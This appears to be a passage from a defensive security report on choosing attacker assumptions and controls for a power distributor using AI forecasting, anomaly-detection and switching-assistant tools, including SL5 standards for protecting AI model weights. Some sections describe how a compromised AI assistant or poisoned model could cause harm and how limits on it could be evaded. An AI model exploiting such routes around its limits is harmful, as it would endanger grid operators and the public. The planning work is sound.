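Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, developed the best-known version of this method, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, begin by assuming that the attacker already has every password, understands the equipment, and has all the tools and engineers the attack requires. The planner doesn't have to choose an attacker, and can concentrate on choosing which outcomes to prevent. The work has four phases:

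1. Agree what counts as an unacceptable loss, list events that could cause it, and rank them.
2. Map the systems behind the worst events, including suppliers and anything the operator trusts without checking.
3. Write out how an attacker would cause each event, and what the attacker would need to reach, do and know.
4. Change the engineering so that a cyberattack cannot cause the event. If that is impossible, improve detection, response and recovery.

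The list in the first phase includes accidents and natural disasters, because an attacker may be able to reproduce them. One of INL's examples is a power plant that lost power while engineers were bringing it into service. The control system failed, neither the auxiliary oil pump nor the emergency pump started, and a steam turbine ran down without lubrication. Repairs cost $12 million, and the plant lost another $30 million in income.

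INL's team scored this event on six criteria, using 0 for no effect, 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high. They multiplied each score by a weight for its importance:

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Duration | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Number of systems affected | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Confidence in the restored system | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 |
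| Total | | | 38 of a possible 70 (54%) |

In the third phase, the team also records which documents an attacker would need, where they are stored and who can read them. At the example distributor, the list would include the grid records exported to the business network for the switching assistant. The team's own files need protection too, because they are close to a finished attack plan.

The fourth phase aims for protections like a float switch on a storage tank. If a PLC controls the pump that fills the tank, an intruder could make the tank overflow. A separate float switch prevents this by physically cutting the pump's power when the liquid gets too high, whatever the PLC does. An attacker working only through computers can't defeat the switch, however skilled they are.

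*Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) reports that INL has used the method with utilities and military sites more than 35 times. In one case, a gas company wanted to know how an attacker could cut off enough gas to affect power stations. The team examined thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets. This is INL's own account, and it includes no comparison with a threat-based assessment of the same pipelines.

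In *Consequence and INL's CCE* (2021), industrial security commentator Dale Peterson criticises the assumption that a determined attacker always gets in. If that were true, the only security controls worth buying would be those that reduce the harm. Peterson thinks defenders can make a successful attack unlikely, though never impossible, and should spend each dollar where it reduces risk most. He also notes that the full CCE process can occupy an INL team and the operator's own staff for six to twelve months. Operators without the time or staff for that could use his shorter version, which is to identify the worst events a cyberattack could cause and then find a way to make each less harmful.

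### Should a security level describe the attacker or the harm?

IEC 62443 defines its security levels by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. The main objection is that a weak attacker can sometimes cause the worst outcome. A loss of power and two pumps that failed to start wrecked the turbine without any attacker. An intruder might need very little skill to interrupt the same supply. If the plant's owner expected only unskilled attackers and chose IEC SL 2, that level would not reflect the $42 million at stake.

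Attacker-based levels also make it difficult to compare a cyber risk with the other risks a company could spend money to reduce, as PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* points out. Many companies therefore define their own levels by consequence, starting with a nuisance alarm.

Cost is also a problem. Waterfall Security's *Cybersecurity in Power Generation* argues that large power plants must always expect attacks by states, but that protecting every network to IEC SL 4 would be "extraordinarily expensive". It recommends first using engineering to eliminate unacceptable outcomes, and considering likelihood only for the rest. Waterfall sells equipment for separating networks, so it benefits from this advice, but INL, which has no such interest, reached a similar conclusion.

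A planner can't determine how strong a control must be from the size of the possible harm, because the strength needed depends on who is trying to get past the control. An electricity distributor may know that a corrupted switching plan could cost $400 million, but it can't tell from that number whether a password, a second proof of identity or a physically separate circuit would be enough.

Braband, of Siemens, describes a committee's attempt to calculate the IEC level directly from risk. A 2015 draft of the standard's part on risk assessment multiplied likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5, then divided the result by 4, the risk it treated as tolerable. After a small correction and rounding down, the result was the target level. A risk of 16 gave IEC SL 3, and a risk of 20 gave IEC SL 4.

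The draft, which failed its vote, did not justify the choice of 4 or explain why a given reduction in risk should correspond to a given type of attacker. Braband also objected to the multiplication, because the numbers 1 to 5, like NIST's ratings, only show rank order. INL's severity scores have the same weakness, but it matters less because INL uses them mainly to decide which events to study first.

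In Industrial Cyber's *The Mental Miser of the OT Security World*, a reviewer of the standard recalls that after the vote, another group of experts mostly agreed that the definitions needed to change and preferred to base them on risk reduction. An IEC representative was reluctant to support such a large change. The reviewer suggests estimating the probability that a defence fails if someone attacks it, which requires no data on how often attacks happen, but that probability still depends on who is attacking.

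The standard's current procedure uses both ideas. IEC describes it as setting target levels based on threat and risk. According to ISAGCA's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2*, assessors first assume that an attack will happen and look for the worst result. In a later, more detailed assessment, they ask who could carry out the attack and whether it would take a state's resources. Security experts still disagree about whether the detailed assessment should keep assuming that the attack happens or cautiously estimate its likelihood from the skill and access it requires.

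It is better for a planner to use the consequences of an attack to decide where to look first, and then use the assumed attacker to decide how strong each control has to be. The planner can leave out the attacker only when something like the float switch makes it impossible for any computer to cause the outcome.

### Why not multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence?

A planner could try to combine the two approaches in one formula:

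risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. US agencies have used versions of this formula to decide which infrastructure to protect against terrorism. Cox (2008) found several faults in it in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*. The invented examples below show how each fault could affect a distributor.

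Threat and vulnerability can rise together, and multiplying their averages then understates the risk. Suppose that one year in ten brings an international crisis. In a crisis year, the probability of an attack is 0.5, and an attack would succeed with probability 0.8 because the attackers have prepared. In other years nobody attacks, and an attack would succeed with probability 0.2. The average threat (the probability of an attack) is 0.05 and the average vulnerability (the probability that an attack would succeed) is 0.26, which multiply to 0.013. The true yearly probability of a successful attack is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, about three times as high.

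**Scoring assets separately can understate the risk of a combined attack.** If two lines supply a town and either can carry the whole load, losing one causes no blackout. An assessor who scores each line separately gives each a consequence of zero and misses the blackout an attacker could cause by cutting both.

**A high risk score does not show where to spend.** The substation with the highest risk may be very expensive to protect, while a cheap change elsewhere might prevent more harm. Peterson makes the same point about the next dollar.

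**The numbers are subjective.** As with NIST's scales, two assessors can score the same substation very differently.

Cox's deeper objection is to the threat term. Attackers respond to defences, so the probability of an attack on one substation depends partly on what the utility does at the others. Cox recommended predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence and using those predictions to choose a defence.

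### Strategic planning

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, built mathematical models of this kind, with examples including the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The defender acts first, and an intelligent attacker who can see the defences acts second. A planner can follow the same logic on paper:

1. List the defences the organisation could afford.
2. For each one, work out what an attacker who knew about it would do next.
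3. Choose the defence that leaves the smallest loss after the attacker has responded.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how a planner can go wrong by skipping the second step. In its example, an attacker has the resources for one of two attacks. Both sides believe attack A has a 0.3 probability of success and attack B has a 0.6 probability. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the death toll of either to 200,000.

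B looks like the attacker's better choice, so a conventional analysis would spend everything on B. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B will work. With probability 0.6 it will, and the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker switches to A. The expected number of lives saved is then:

Protect heavily against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Protect lightly against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

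The conventional plan saves fewer lives because it is based on what the defender knows, while the attacker will act on what they have learned by the time of the attack. This matters for pre-positioning because an intruder who has spent years in a utility's network has had time to find out which attacks would work.

An attacker who waits for a day when success is nearly certain has a higher chance of success than the average across all days. Brown and Cox advise a planner who doesn't know what the attacker has learned to consider every plausible set of probabilities and choose the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

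A weakness of the method is that the planner has to guess what the attacker wants. Assuming that the attacker sees every defence is reasonable for an OC4 group that has stolen the network diagrams, but much too generous for someone who scans the internet for default passwords. A planner who assumed it of every attacker could overspend.

### The distributor's choice in numbers

The distributor is considering three plans to protect itself against sabotage through its switching assistant. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars a year. The letter p stands for the probability that a state attempts such sabotage in a given year.

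- Plan A keeps ordinary protections. It costs 1, and an attempt succeeds half the time with a loss of 400.
- Plan B makes the assistant and its suppliers much harder to compromise. It costs 6 and cuts the chance of success to 10%.
- Plan C keeps plan A's protections but limits how much of the network can be switched on the AI's advice. It costs 2, and an attempt still succeeds half the time, but the loss cannot exceed 50.

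The total expected cost of each plan is its price plus the expected loss:

Plan A: 1 + 0.5 × 400 × p = 1 + 200p

Plan B: 6 + 0.1 × 400 × p = 6 + 40p

Plan C: 2 + 0.5 × 50 × p = 2 + 25p

| Yearly chance of an attempt (p) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| 3% | 7.0 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 11.0 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 21.0 | 10.0 | 4.5 |

Plan B beats plan A only if p is above 3.1%. Plan C beats plan A if p is above about 0.6%, and it beats plan B at any value of p because it costs less and leaves a smaller expected loss per attempt.

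This calculation multiplies the same three factors that Cox criticised, so its totals are poor estimates of the distributor's real risk. It is more useful for finding where the decision changes. With plan C available, the distributor only has to decide whether p is above 0.6%, so it doesn't matter that nobody can say whether p is 2% or 8%.

#### Why limiting the harm takes less guesswork

The distributor has to guess both how often a state will try and how capable it will be. A wrong guess about frequency changes the total least under plan C. If p turns out to be 10% instead of 1%, the total rises by 18 under plan A, by 3.6 under plan B and by 2.25 under plan C.

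A wrong guess about capability matters even more. Plan B's 10% chance of success holds only for the attacker the planner assumed. If a stronger attacker succeeds half the time, plan B costs 6 + 200p, which is 5 more than plan A at every value of p. Plan C would cost only 2 + 50p, or 4.5 when p is 5%, even if the attacker always succeeded.

Plan C assumes instead that the limit holds. If the limit is a software setting that an intruder can change, the loss goes back to 400 and the distributor has paid for nothing. The planner therefore still has to decide which attacker to assume, but only for the limit instead of the whole assistant and its suppliers. A limit is usually much simpler than a language model, so engineers have a better chance of testing it thoroughly.

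The limit does not have to be exact. When p is 5%, plan C still beats plan B as long as the largest possible loss is below 240.

#### If plan C is not available

Some systems can't work within such a limit. During a storm, for example, the distributor might need to switch large parts of its network quickly. It would then have to choose between plans A and B, and its guess about p would matter again.

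Brown and Cox's advice helps here. If the planner thinks p could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the worst total is 21 under plan A and 10 under plan B, so plan B is safer. If the planner is sure p is at most 2%, the worst total is 5 under plan A and 6.8 under plan B, so plan A is better.

A distributor might also choose plan B at a lower probability than the calculation suggests, because a $400 million loss could bankrupt the company. The calculation counts a 1% chance of that loss the same as a certain loss of $4 million.

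#### If the attacker reacts

So far p and the route of attack have stayed the same under every plan. Suppose instead that the attacker sees the distributor's choice and could attack the control software directly. An attempt by that route succeeds 20% of the time and costs the distributor 400, so its expected loss is 80. None of the three plans affects it. An attacker who wants to do the most damage compares the two routes:

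| Plan | Expected loss per attempt through the assistant | Expected loss per attempt on the control software | Attacker's choice | New total | Total when p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 80 | Assistant | 1 + 200p | 11 |
| B | 40 | 80 | Control software | 6 + 80p | 10 |
| C | 25 | 80 | Control software | 2 + 80p | 6 |

Plan C is still the best of the three when p is 5%, but its saving over plan A falls from 7.75 to 5. The threshold for plan B rises, so it now beats plan A only when p exceeds 4.2%. Once either plan is in place, spending more on the assistant would achieve nothing because the attacker has moved elsewhere, so the next dollar should go to the control software.

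An attacker could also give up, which would make plans B and C look better than they do here, or wait for an easier day. The planner can't predict which, but asking where an attacker would go next is still worthwhile for every control.

### An attacker for each AI component

The distributor's three AI components can do different kinds of harm, so it makes little sense to assume the same attacker for all of them. The choices below are judgements based on RAND's classes. They assume that every attacker has AI about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, and that the distributor has adopted plan C.

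| What to protect | Worst likely outcome | Attacker to assume | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster | A badly arranged network and an overloaded line | OC3, including an insider | Staff would see large errors the next day, and a state has better ways to cause a blackout |
| Anomaly detector | An intruder stays hidden for months | OC4 | Patient attackers gain the most from blinding it |
| Switching assistant | A dangerous plan reaches the engineer | OC3 | The limit contains most of the harm |
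| Limit on what can be switched on the assistant's advice | A wide blackout | OC4, with the assistant and its vendor already compromised | The calculation fails if the limit fails |

For the last row, the planner should assume the attacker can compromise the assistant's vendor and design the limit to hold even then. Without a limit, the assistant would need protection against OC4, and much of that work would have to happen at the vendor, which the distributor doesn't control.

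Plan C limits the size of a blackout but does not protect repair crews, because making a single line live at the wrong moment can kill someone. The planner should treat a crew member's death as a separate outcome and assume an OC4 attacker for any safeguard that protects the crew.

The table does not include OC5, an attacker with 1,000 specialists and a billion dollars. The IAEA, like the NRC, wants a threat level set above which protection is mainly the government's job. No such level exists for the example distributor, but the distributor could not realistically keep out an OC5 attacker. It can still prepare to restore power by hand after such an attack.

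### Who approves the choice, and what reopens it?

In INL's method, the team presents its ranked list of worst events to the organisation's decision makers, who must agree with it and commit staff and money before the work continues. Braband has the operator and the safety authority decide together which railway attackers to assume. For nuclear sites, the IAEA assigns the final decision to a government authority, after operators explain what each option would cost them.

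Nobody tells the example distributor which attacker to assume, so its board should approve the choice. The board answers for a $400 million loss and can weigh it against the company's other risks. Security staff and control engineers should prepare the proposal together, because neither group alone knows both what an intruder could do and how the grid would respond. It would be unwise to leave the decision to either the security manager or the manager of the AI project, because assuming a strong attacker helps justify the security manager's budget and assuming a weak one makes the AI project cheaper.

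The board should also see which attackers the planner left out and why. The IAEA recommends recording the reasons and reconsidering an excluded adversary if new information undermines them. From a short note such as "OC5 excluded because we supply no military sites", a later manager would know when to change the plan.

IAEA gives every 12 to 18 months as an example of how often to review such descriptions, and lists events that should trigger an earlier review. For the distributor, these would include:

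- An attack anywhere that shows a new capability, such as the route through a private mobile network that CERT Polska reported in August 2026.
- A theft of grid diagrams, settings or project files.
- A change in what an AI component may do, such as permission for the assistant to operate switches by itself.
- A new AI vendor, or a new model supplier behind the existing one.
- The release of an open-weight model that gives a weaker class of attacker a capability the plan had reserved for a stronger one.
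- A new customer whose supply a foreign government might want to cut, such as a military base.
- A change in the law or in how much help the government will provide.

A review may leave the adversary model unchanged. In the example, if news raised p from 2% to 6%, a distributor that had already adopted plan C would not need to change anything. If no limit were possible, the same news would be a reason to replace plan A with plan B.

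Some warnings leave no time for a review. The IAEA suggests agreeing in advance on a few threat levels and the extra measures that operators will take at each. For example, the distributor could decide now that its engineers will stop using the assistant during an international crisis. The control room could then act on a government warning the same day, without waiting for the board to meet.

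## Which controls change when the assumed attacker is a state?

Most of the example distributor's defences would be the same whether it expected a ransomware gang or a foreign intelligence service. Either attacker can use a default password, so the company has to change it. The defences differ where a control that stops a gang would fail against a state because of the state's patience, access to suppliers, knowledge of secret software flaws, recruits or wartime aims.

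This table compares the plan for a criminal attacker with the plan for a state attacker. The criminal attacker is an outside gang in OC3, and the state attacker runs an OC4 operation to gain lasting, hidden access. The entries are judgements.

| Control | Plan against criminals | Plan against a state | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins, updates and exposed devices | Replace default passwords, require a second proof of identity for remote logins, take controllers off the internet | The same | None |
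| Monitoring | Respond to alerts | Also search for intruders who have set off no alert | Strengthened |
| Backups | Recent offline copies for a quick restart | Also copies that the company can show an intruder never touched | Strengthened |
| Suppliers | Review a supplier's security before signing | Also trace where software and parts came from, and keep a second source for critical ones | Strengthened |
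| Network boundaries | Firewalls between office and control networks | One-way links where data only has to leave, and a way to cut the control network off | New |
| Dangerous changes | One authorised person | Two people | New |
| Manual operation | Hours or days, until the computers are back | Weeks, under repeated attack | Strengthened |

### What the published standards add

NIST's list of controls for this kind of attacker is Special Publication (SP) 800-172. NIST wrote it for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified federal information, and an agency can put the requirements into a contract when the information concerns a critical programme or a high-value asset. The distributor probably has no such contract but can still use controls from the list. NIST says the current edition, Pillitteri and Ross (2026), *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified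 Information*, expands the requirements on access, network segmentation, asset management and supply chains.

The attacker in SP 800-172 is an "advanced persistent threat". In the final draft of the new edition, Ross and Pillitteri (2025) define this as an adversary with the expertise and resources to create opportunities by cyber, physical and deceptive means. It keeps trying over a long period, adapts to the defences it meets, and may only want to position itself to act later. The definition does not name a government, but Ross spoke of "state-level hackers" when NIST released the 2021 edition, according to Defense One's *NIST posts enhanced requirements for protecting CUI* (2021).

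Ross and Pillitteri assume that a state attacker may get in despite the best safeguards. They therefore group controls by three aims: making the system hard to penetrate, limiting the damage an intruder can do, and keeping essential work going during an attack. They advise organisations to choose from all three groups. Their main measures include isolating networks, requiring two people to approve actions, rebuilding systems regularly, and setting up decoys that let defenders study intruders. The new edition also gives more weight to the integrity and availability of information, which matter more to a distributor than secrecy does.

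IEC 62443 adds similar requirements at its two highest levels. At IEC SL 3, a control system must be able to collect its security records centrally, protect messages cryptographically against alteration, and block all communication across a zone's boundary (island mode). At IEC SL 4, it must also be able to require two people to approve actions that could seriously affect the physical process, and to physically isolate critical control networks from less critical ones. These requirements cover only a system's capabilities, so an operator can buy a system certified to IEC SL 4 and never switch on two-person approval.

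RAND places some of these controls lower on its scale, at SL3, because OC3 includes insiders as well as gangs. They are approval by several people, decoys and frequent comparison with a trusted configuration. At SL3, RAND also includes the basic NIST requirements that SP 800-172 builds on, and looks ahead to the top level of a US defence department certification that draws on SP 800-172. A company could therefore meet much of SP 800-172 and still fall short of what RAND thinks is needed against an OC4 operation.

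### Hidden access: hunting and rebuilding

A state intruder may go undetected for years, as Volt Typhoon did in American utilities, so an operator that responds only to alerts may never respond to it. In threat hunting, analysts assume that someone is already inside and look for traces. They might find an engineer's account active at night on a computer the engineer never uses, or a controller program that differs from the saved copy. They need logs that start before the intrusion, and few had survived at the smaller Polish heating plant.

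Hidden access also changes which backups the distributor can trust. If a gang got in last week, the distributor can restore last month's copy, but if an intruder has been inside for five years, every copy from those years may contain the intruder's changes. The distributor therefore needs copies with a known history, such as the vendor's original installation files and the controller programs its engineers checked when they put each substation into service. It can calculate a hash of each file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and keep the hashes offline for comparison.

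Ross and Pillitteri also recommend returning systems to a known state at regular intervals, even when nobody has found an intruder, because this can remove an intruder the hunters missed. But an intruder with stolen passwords can log back in, so the distributor has to change the passwords at the same time. It also has to wait for a planned outage at each substation, and an intruder elsewhere on the network may return to a substation that engineers have just cleaned. The distributor could reduce that risk by first rebuilding the computers that connect substations to one another.

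### Compromised suppliers: provenance and second sources

A review of a supplier's security can screen out a careless company, but it does much less against a state that has broken into a careful one, because the supplier doesn't know that the state has tampered with its product. The customer then has to examine the product as well as the company. Provenance checks establish who made each part or piece of software, who handled it before delivery, and whether anyone changed it.

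The most detailed published requirements are in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers. It requires an organisation to keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by importance, pass its security requirements down to subcontractors, and examine its supply chain to a depth of three tiers. It also requires the organisation to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. A distributor could afford to keep the inventory and add the contract terms, but probably couldn't afford to X-ray its hardware.

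A second supplier can serve two purposes. If the company keeps an alternative product ready, it can drop a compromised one without stopping work. If it puts two products in series, an attacker has to defeat both. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, on each encrypted link between sites.

A second device in series adds protection only to the extent that the two devices fail independently. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each device. If the chances are independent, the attacker defeats both 1% of the time. But if both manufacturers use the same chip, and there is a 5% chance that the attacker knows a flaw in it that defeats both devices, the attacker gets through at least 5% of the time. The same problem could arise with AI if a distributor kept a second switching assistant in reserve and both vendors had built on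 the same language model.

### Zero-days: one-way links and isolation

Software updates stop most criminals because most criminals use flaws that vendors have already fixed. No update exists for a zero-day, so the operator has to make the flawed software hard to reach or limit what an attacker gains by reaching it. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at its SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, partly because a state may have enough zero-days to get through several layers.

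Some barriers don't depend on software. A data diode carries data in one direction only, for example with a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other. An attacker who takes over every computer on the receiving side still can't send a signal back.

The distributor exports records from its control network to its business network, where the switching assistant reads them. Data needs to flow only in that direction, so a data diode would suit the link. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out and no outside system has lasting access back in. The diode would protect the control network from an intruder in the assistant, but it would not protect the exported map of the grid, which would still be on the business network.

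One-way links can't replace every connection. The control room has to send commands to substations and receive readings from them. Engineers have to bring in software updates and new versions of the load forecaster, and each delivery could carry malicious code across the boundary. For connections that must run both ways, the distributor can limit each one to the few kinds of message the equipment needs and prepare to cut it in an emergency. It should also count cellular modems and private mobile networks as connections, since attackers used such a network to reach the Polish plant.

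### Recruited insiders: two-person approval

Background checks and narrow permissions limit what a disgruntled employee can do, but a state can recruit someone who passed the checks and holds the permissions it needs. If a dangerous change requires two people, the state has to recruit both or deceive one of them.

Two-person approval also helps against stolen passwords, because an outsider then needs two accounts. It works best when the two people approve from separate computers, since an intruder who controls a shared one could approve as both. In its general catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. NIST also warns about requiring two approvals for actions that public safety may demand at once. A control room engineer who sees a power line down on a school playground must be able to cut the power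 without first finding a colleague.

The distributor should therefore apply the rule to changes that can wait, such as new thresholds for the anomaly detector, a replacement forecaster or edits to the network records. Currently, the assistant drafts a switching plan and one engineer approves it and carries it out. The engineer is the only person who approves the plan, so a state that has compromised the assistant would have to get past only the engineer.

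### A wartime attack: running by hand for weeks

Two months after the 2015 blackout, the Ukrainian distributors' control systems were still not fully working. A company that expects attacks from criminals can plan to work by hand until it has restored its backups. In a war, state attackers may return as soon as the company's computers are running again, and its vendors' engineers may be busy with other victims.

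An invented staffing problem shows why weeks are so much harder than days. Suppose that the distributor has 40 substations where someone must be present at all times when remote control is down. That takes 40 × 24 = 960 hours of work a day. With 80 trained people on 12-hour shifts, the company can just cover it for two days. If people work 40 hours a week, it needs

(960 × 7) / 40 = 168 people

The company would have to train 88 more people, perhaps retired staff, contractors or employees from other departments. It would also need paper diagrams, radios that work without the public telephone network, and fuel for vehicles. None of this is cybersecurity equipment, so a security budget may leave it out.

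AI can make manual operation harder. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. The distributor's engineers may still be able to correct a plan the assistant drafts after they can no longer write one quickly themselves.

### Controls for the AI components

In their December 2025 joint guidance, CISA and its eight partner agencies write about malicious actors in general and do not specify an attacker level. They mention foreign governments mainly to warn that suppliers based abroad may have to obey them. Every operator therefore gets the same list of controls and has to decide how strong to make them.

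The agencies first advise operators to ask whether they need AI or whether an established tool would do. They then recommend contracts that require a vendor to disclose how its product uses AI, list the software inside it and explain where the model runs. The vendor should report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and the operator should be able to switch AI features off. The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

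#### Signed models and data

An operator that assumes a supplier has been compromised has good reason to want signed models, although the joint guidance does not recommend them. To sign a model, the vendor calculates a hash of the file and encrypts it with a secret key. The operator's computer uses the matching public key to check that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. A meter can sign its readings the same way, so the forecaster can reject any that someone changed in storage.

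Checking the signature would reveal that someone had swapped the forecaster's file on the distributor's own servers, but not that the vendor had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, because the vendor would sign the corrupted model as usual. An attacker who controlled the vendor's release process could probably get a valid signature too. Signing protects the route from the vendor to the distributor, so the distributor needs other controls in case the vendor is compromised.

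#### Limits, physical checks and a fallback

Limits on what a model may do still work when the model is compromised, if something outside the model enforces them. CISA and its partners recommend keeping a person involved in decisions and setting safety thresholds wherever AI changes control settings. If the attacker is a state, the distributor also has to ask who could change those thresholds.

The distributor has chosen to limit how much of the network its staff can switch when they follow the assistant's advice. If the limit applied only to plans labelled as AI-drafted, an intruder could evade it by removing the label. A safer option would be a separate device between the control room and the substations that caps all remote switching. Engineers could still lift the cap during a storm, but this would require two people with physical keys. The device would also restrain an intruder who attacked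 the control software directly, which a limit on the assistant alone would not. In an emergency, engineers would need a way to cut power to any single line regardless of the cap.

A physical check is useful only if the attacker can't falsify it along with the data it checks. The joint guidance suggests training staff to compare AI output with other sources, including voltage readings, vibration and their own senses. The distributor's grid-analysis program and the assistant read the same network records, so the program is not a fully independent check. A crew member who looks at a switch and tests whether a line is live gets the answer directly from the equipment.

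CISA and its partners also recommend deciding in advance when to return to conventional automation or manual work, for example when an AI system's accuracy falls below a set threshold. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will try to keep accuracy above that threshold, so the distributor should also switch to the fallback on a schedule and compare the results.

The next table applies these controls to the distributor. It assumes the attacker chosen earlier for each component, so the detector needs stronger controls than the forecaster.

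| | Load forecaster | Anomaly detector | Switching assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker to assume | OC3 | OC4 | OC3, but OC4 for the cap on switching |
| Signed models and data | Check the model's signature at every start; sign meter readings where the meters allow it | Also compare the file with a hash kept offline; train only on traffic recorded just after a rebuild | Accept only signed updates and try them away from live records; sign approved manuals and network records |
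| Limit on what it may do | Send any forecast outside the range of past demand to a person | Receive a copy of traffic over a one-way link, with no power to change anything | Draft plans only; a separate device caps remote switching |
| Independent check | Compare with actual demand the next day | Stage harmless test intrusions; have analysts examine traffic that the detector passed as normal | Have crews confirm switch positions and test that a line is dead before work |
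| Non-AI fallback | Demand on the same weekday last week, adjusted for the weather | Fixed rules that flag any device or command not on an approved list | Plans written by engineers, often enough to stay in practice |
| Two people must approve | A new model | New thresholds or retraining | Changes to network records; lifting the cap |

Most of these controls cost little compared with securing the vendor. The hardest part is probably getting clean training data for the detector, since even a newly rebuilt network may contain an intruder the engineers missed. The fixed rules matter because they aren't trained on traffic, although an intruder who used only approved devices and commands could still get past them.

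### Controls designed for OC5

The distributor left OC5 attackers out of its adversary model, but some developers of advanced AI plan for them. RAND's experts scored 38 ways to steal model weights and judged eight of them likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. A developer needs the measures against those eight only if it plans for attackers at OC4 or above.

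The experts disagreed widely about how much security would be enough. Some thought RAND SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

#### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Their standard, a preliminary draft from March 2026, assumes an OC5 attacker, as defined by RAND. It contains 43 controls in ten families, including 14 on buying and suppliers and 11 on networks and communications. They adapted 42 of the controls from NIST's general catalogue and took the other, on keeping an inventory of suppliers, from NIST's supply chain guidance. The draft covers only measures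 that take years to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues expect a complete standard to need many more.

| Area | Examples of requirements | What the authors have not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | No connection to outside networks; extra isolation for computers that hold model weights | Whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state |
| Buildings | Shielding against stray radio signals; entrances with two interlocking doors | Whether a company can credibly certify its own building |
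| Chips | AI processors that run only signed code and keep their memory from the computer around them | Whether suitable chips will be available in time |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting; two authorised people always present in secure areas | Whether private vetting is enough without government help |
| Incoming data | Hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening | Whether screening can reliably detect poisoned data |

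Many of these controls are on the list because they take a long time to put in place. A chip maker has to design security features into a processor before manufacturing starts, so customers have to ask for them before then. The radio shielding around racks that hold the most sensitive models has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, and is difficult to add to a finished data centre. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and that the AI data centres now under construction are not on track to resist advanced states.

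The task force wants companies to build the facilities and hire the people now so that they could reach RAND SL5 soon after deciding to, but it doesn't expect them to work under all these restrictions immediately. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the target is three to six months, and current best practice at AI companies does not reach SL5.

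One of the controls shows both the strength of these measures and how poorly some of them transfer to a power grid. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that limits how fast data can leave the computers holding model weights. Suppose that the weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over an ordinary data centre link of 10 billion bits a second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. If hardware caps the link at 1 million bits a second, the copy takes 185 days:

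16,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 16,000,000 seconds

The cap on outbound data works even if nobody notices the theft, as long as the weights are much larger than anything the computers need to send out. The distributor's forecaster and grid diagrams are small enough to leak quickly even under the cap. A command to open a breaker is smaller still, so the cap would do nothing to prevent a blackout.

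AI companies and electricity distributors also have different priorities. RAND SL5 puts security so far ahead of availability that engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to fix a critical fault. An AI company can shut its model down for a day to protect it, but a distributor that shut down its grid to protect it would cause the outage the attacker wanted.

#### RAND's secure data centre

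*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, August 2026) describes a design for a data centre that runs trained models under OC5 conditions. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with data diodes, and uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified. RAND says companies could build such centres today with proven technology.

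That is more optimistic than RAND's view in 2024, but the earlier study also covered protecting models during training and research, when many people need to change the software. The new design only runs finished models and has as few features as possible. RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so the claim has not yet been tested in a working centre.

The design is burdensome to operate because its users have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND acknowledges that these restrictions make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young (2026) describe similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent, removed every step and feature the centre could do without, and concluded that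 adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". The decisions in this table are theirs, and the other two columns are judgements.

| Decision | What it makes harder for an attacker | What it costs the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent service that tolerates delay | Sustained contact with the system | No answers on demand |
| Fixed software and no networking | Remote break-ins and corrupted updates | Slow improvements; known faults remain |
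| Custom, special-purpose design | Use of flaws found in common products | Few suppliers and expensive repairs |
| Restricted physical inputs | Tampered parts and infected devices | Slow deliveries and upgrades |
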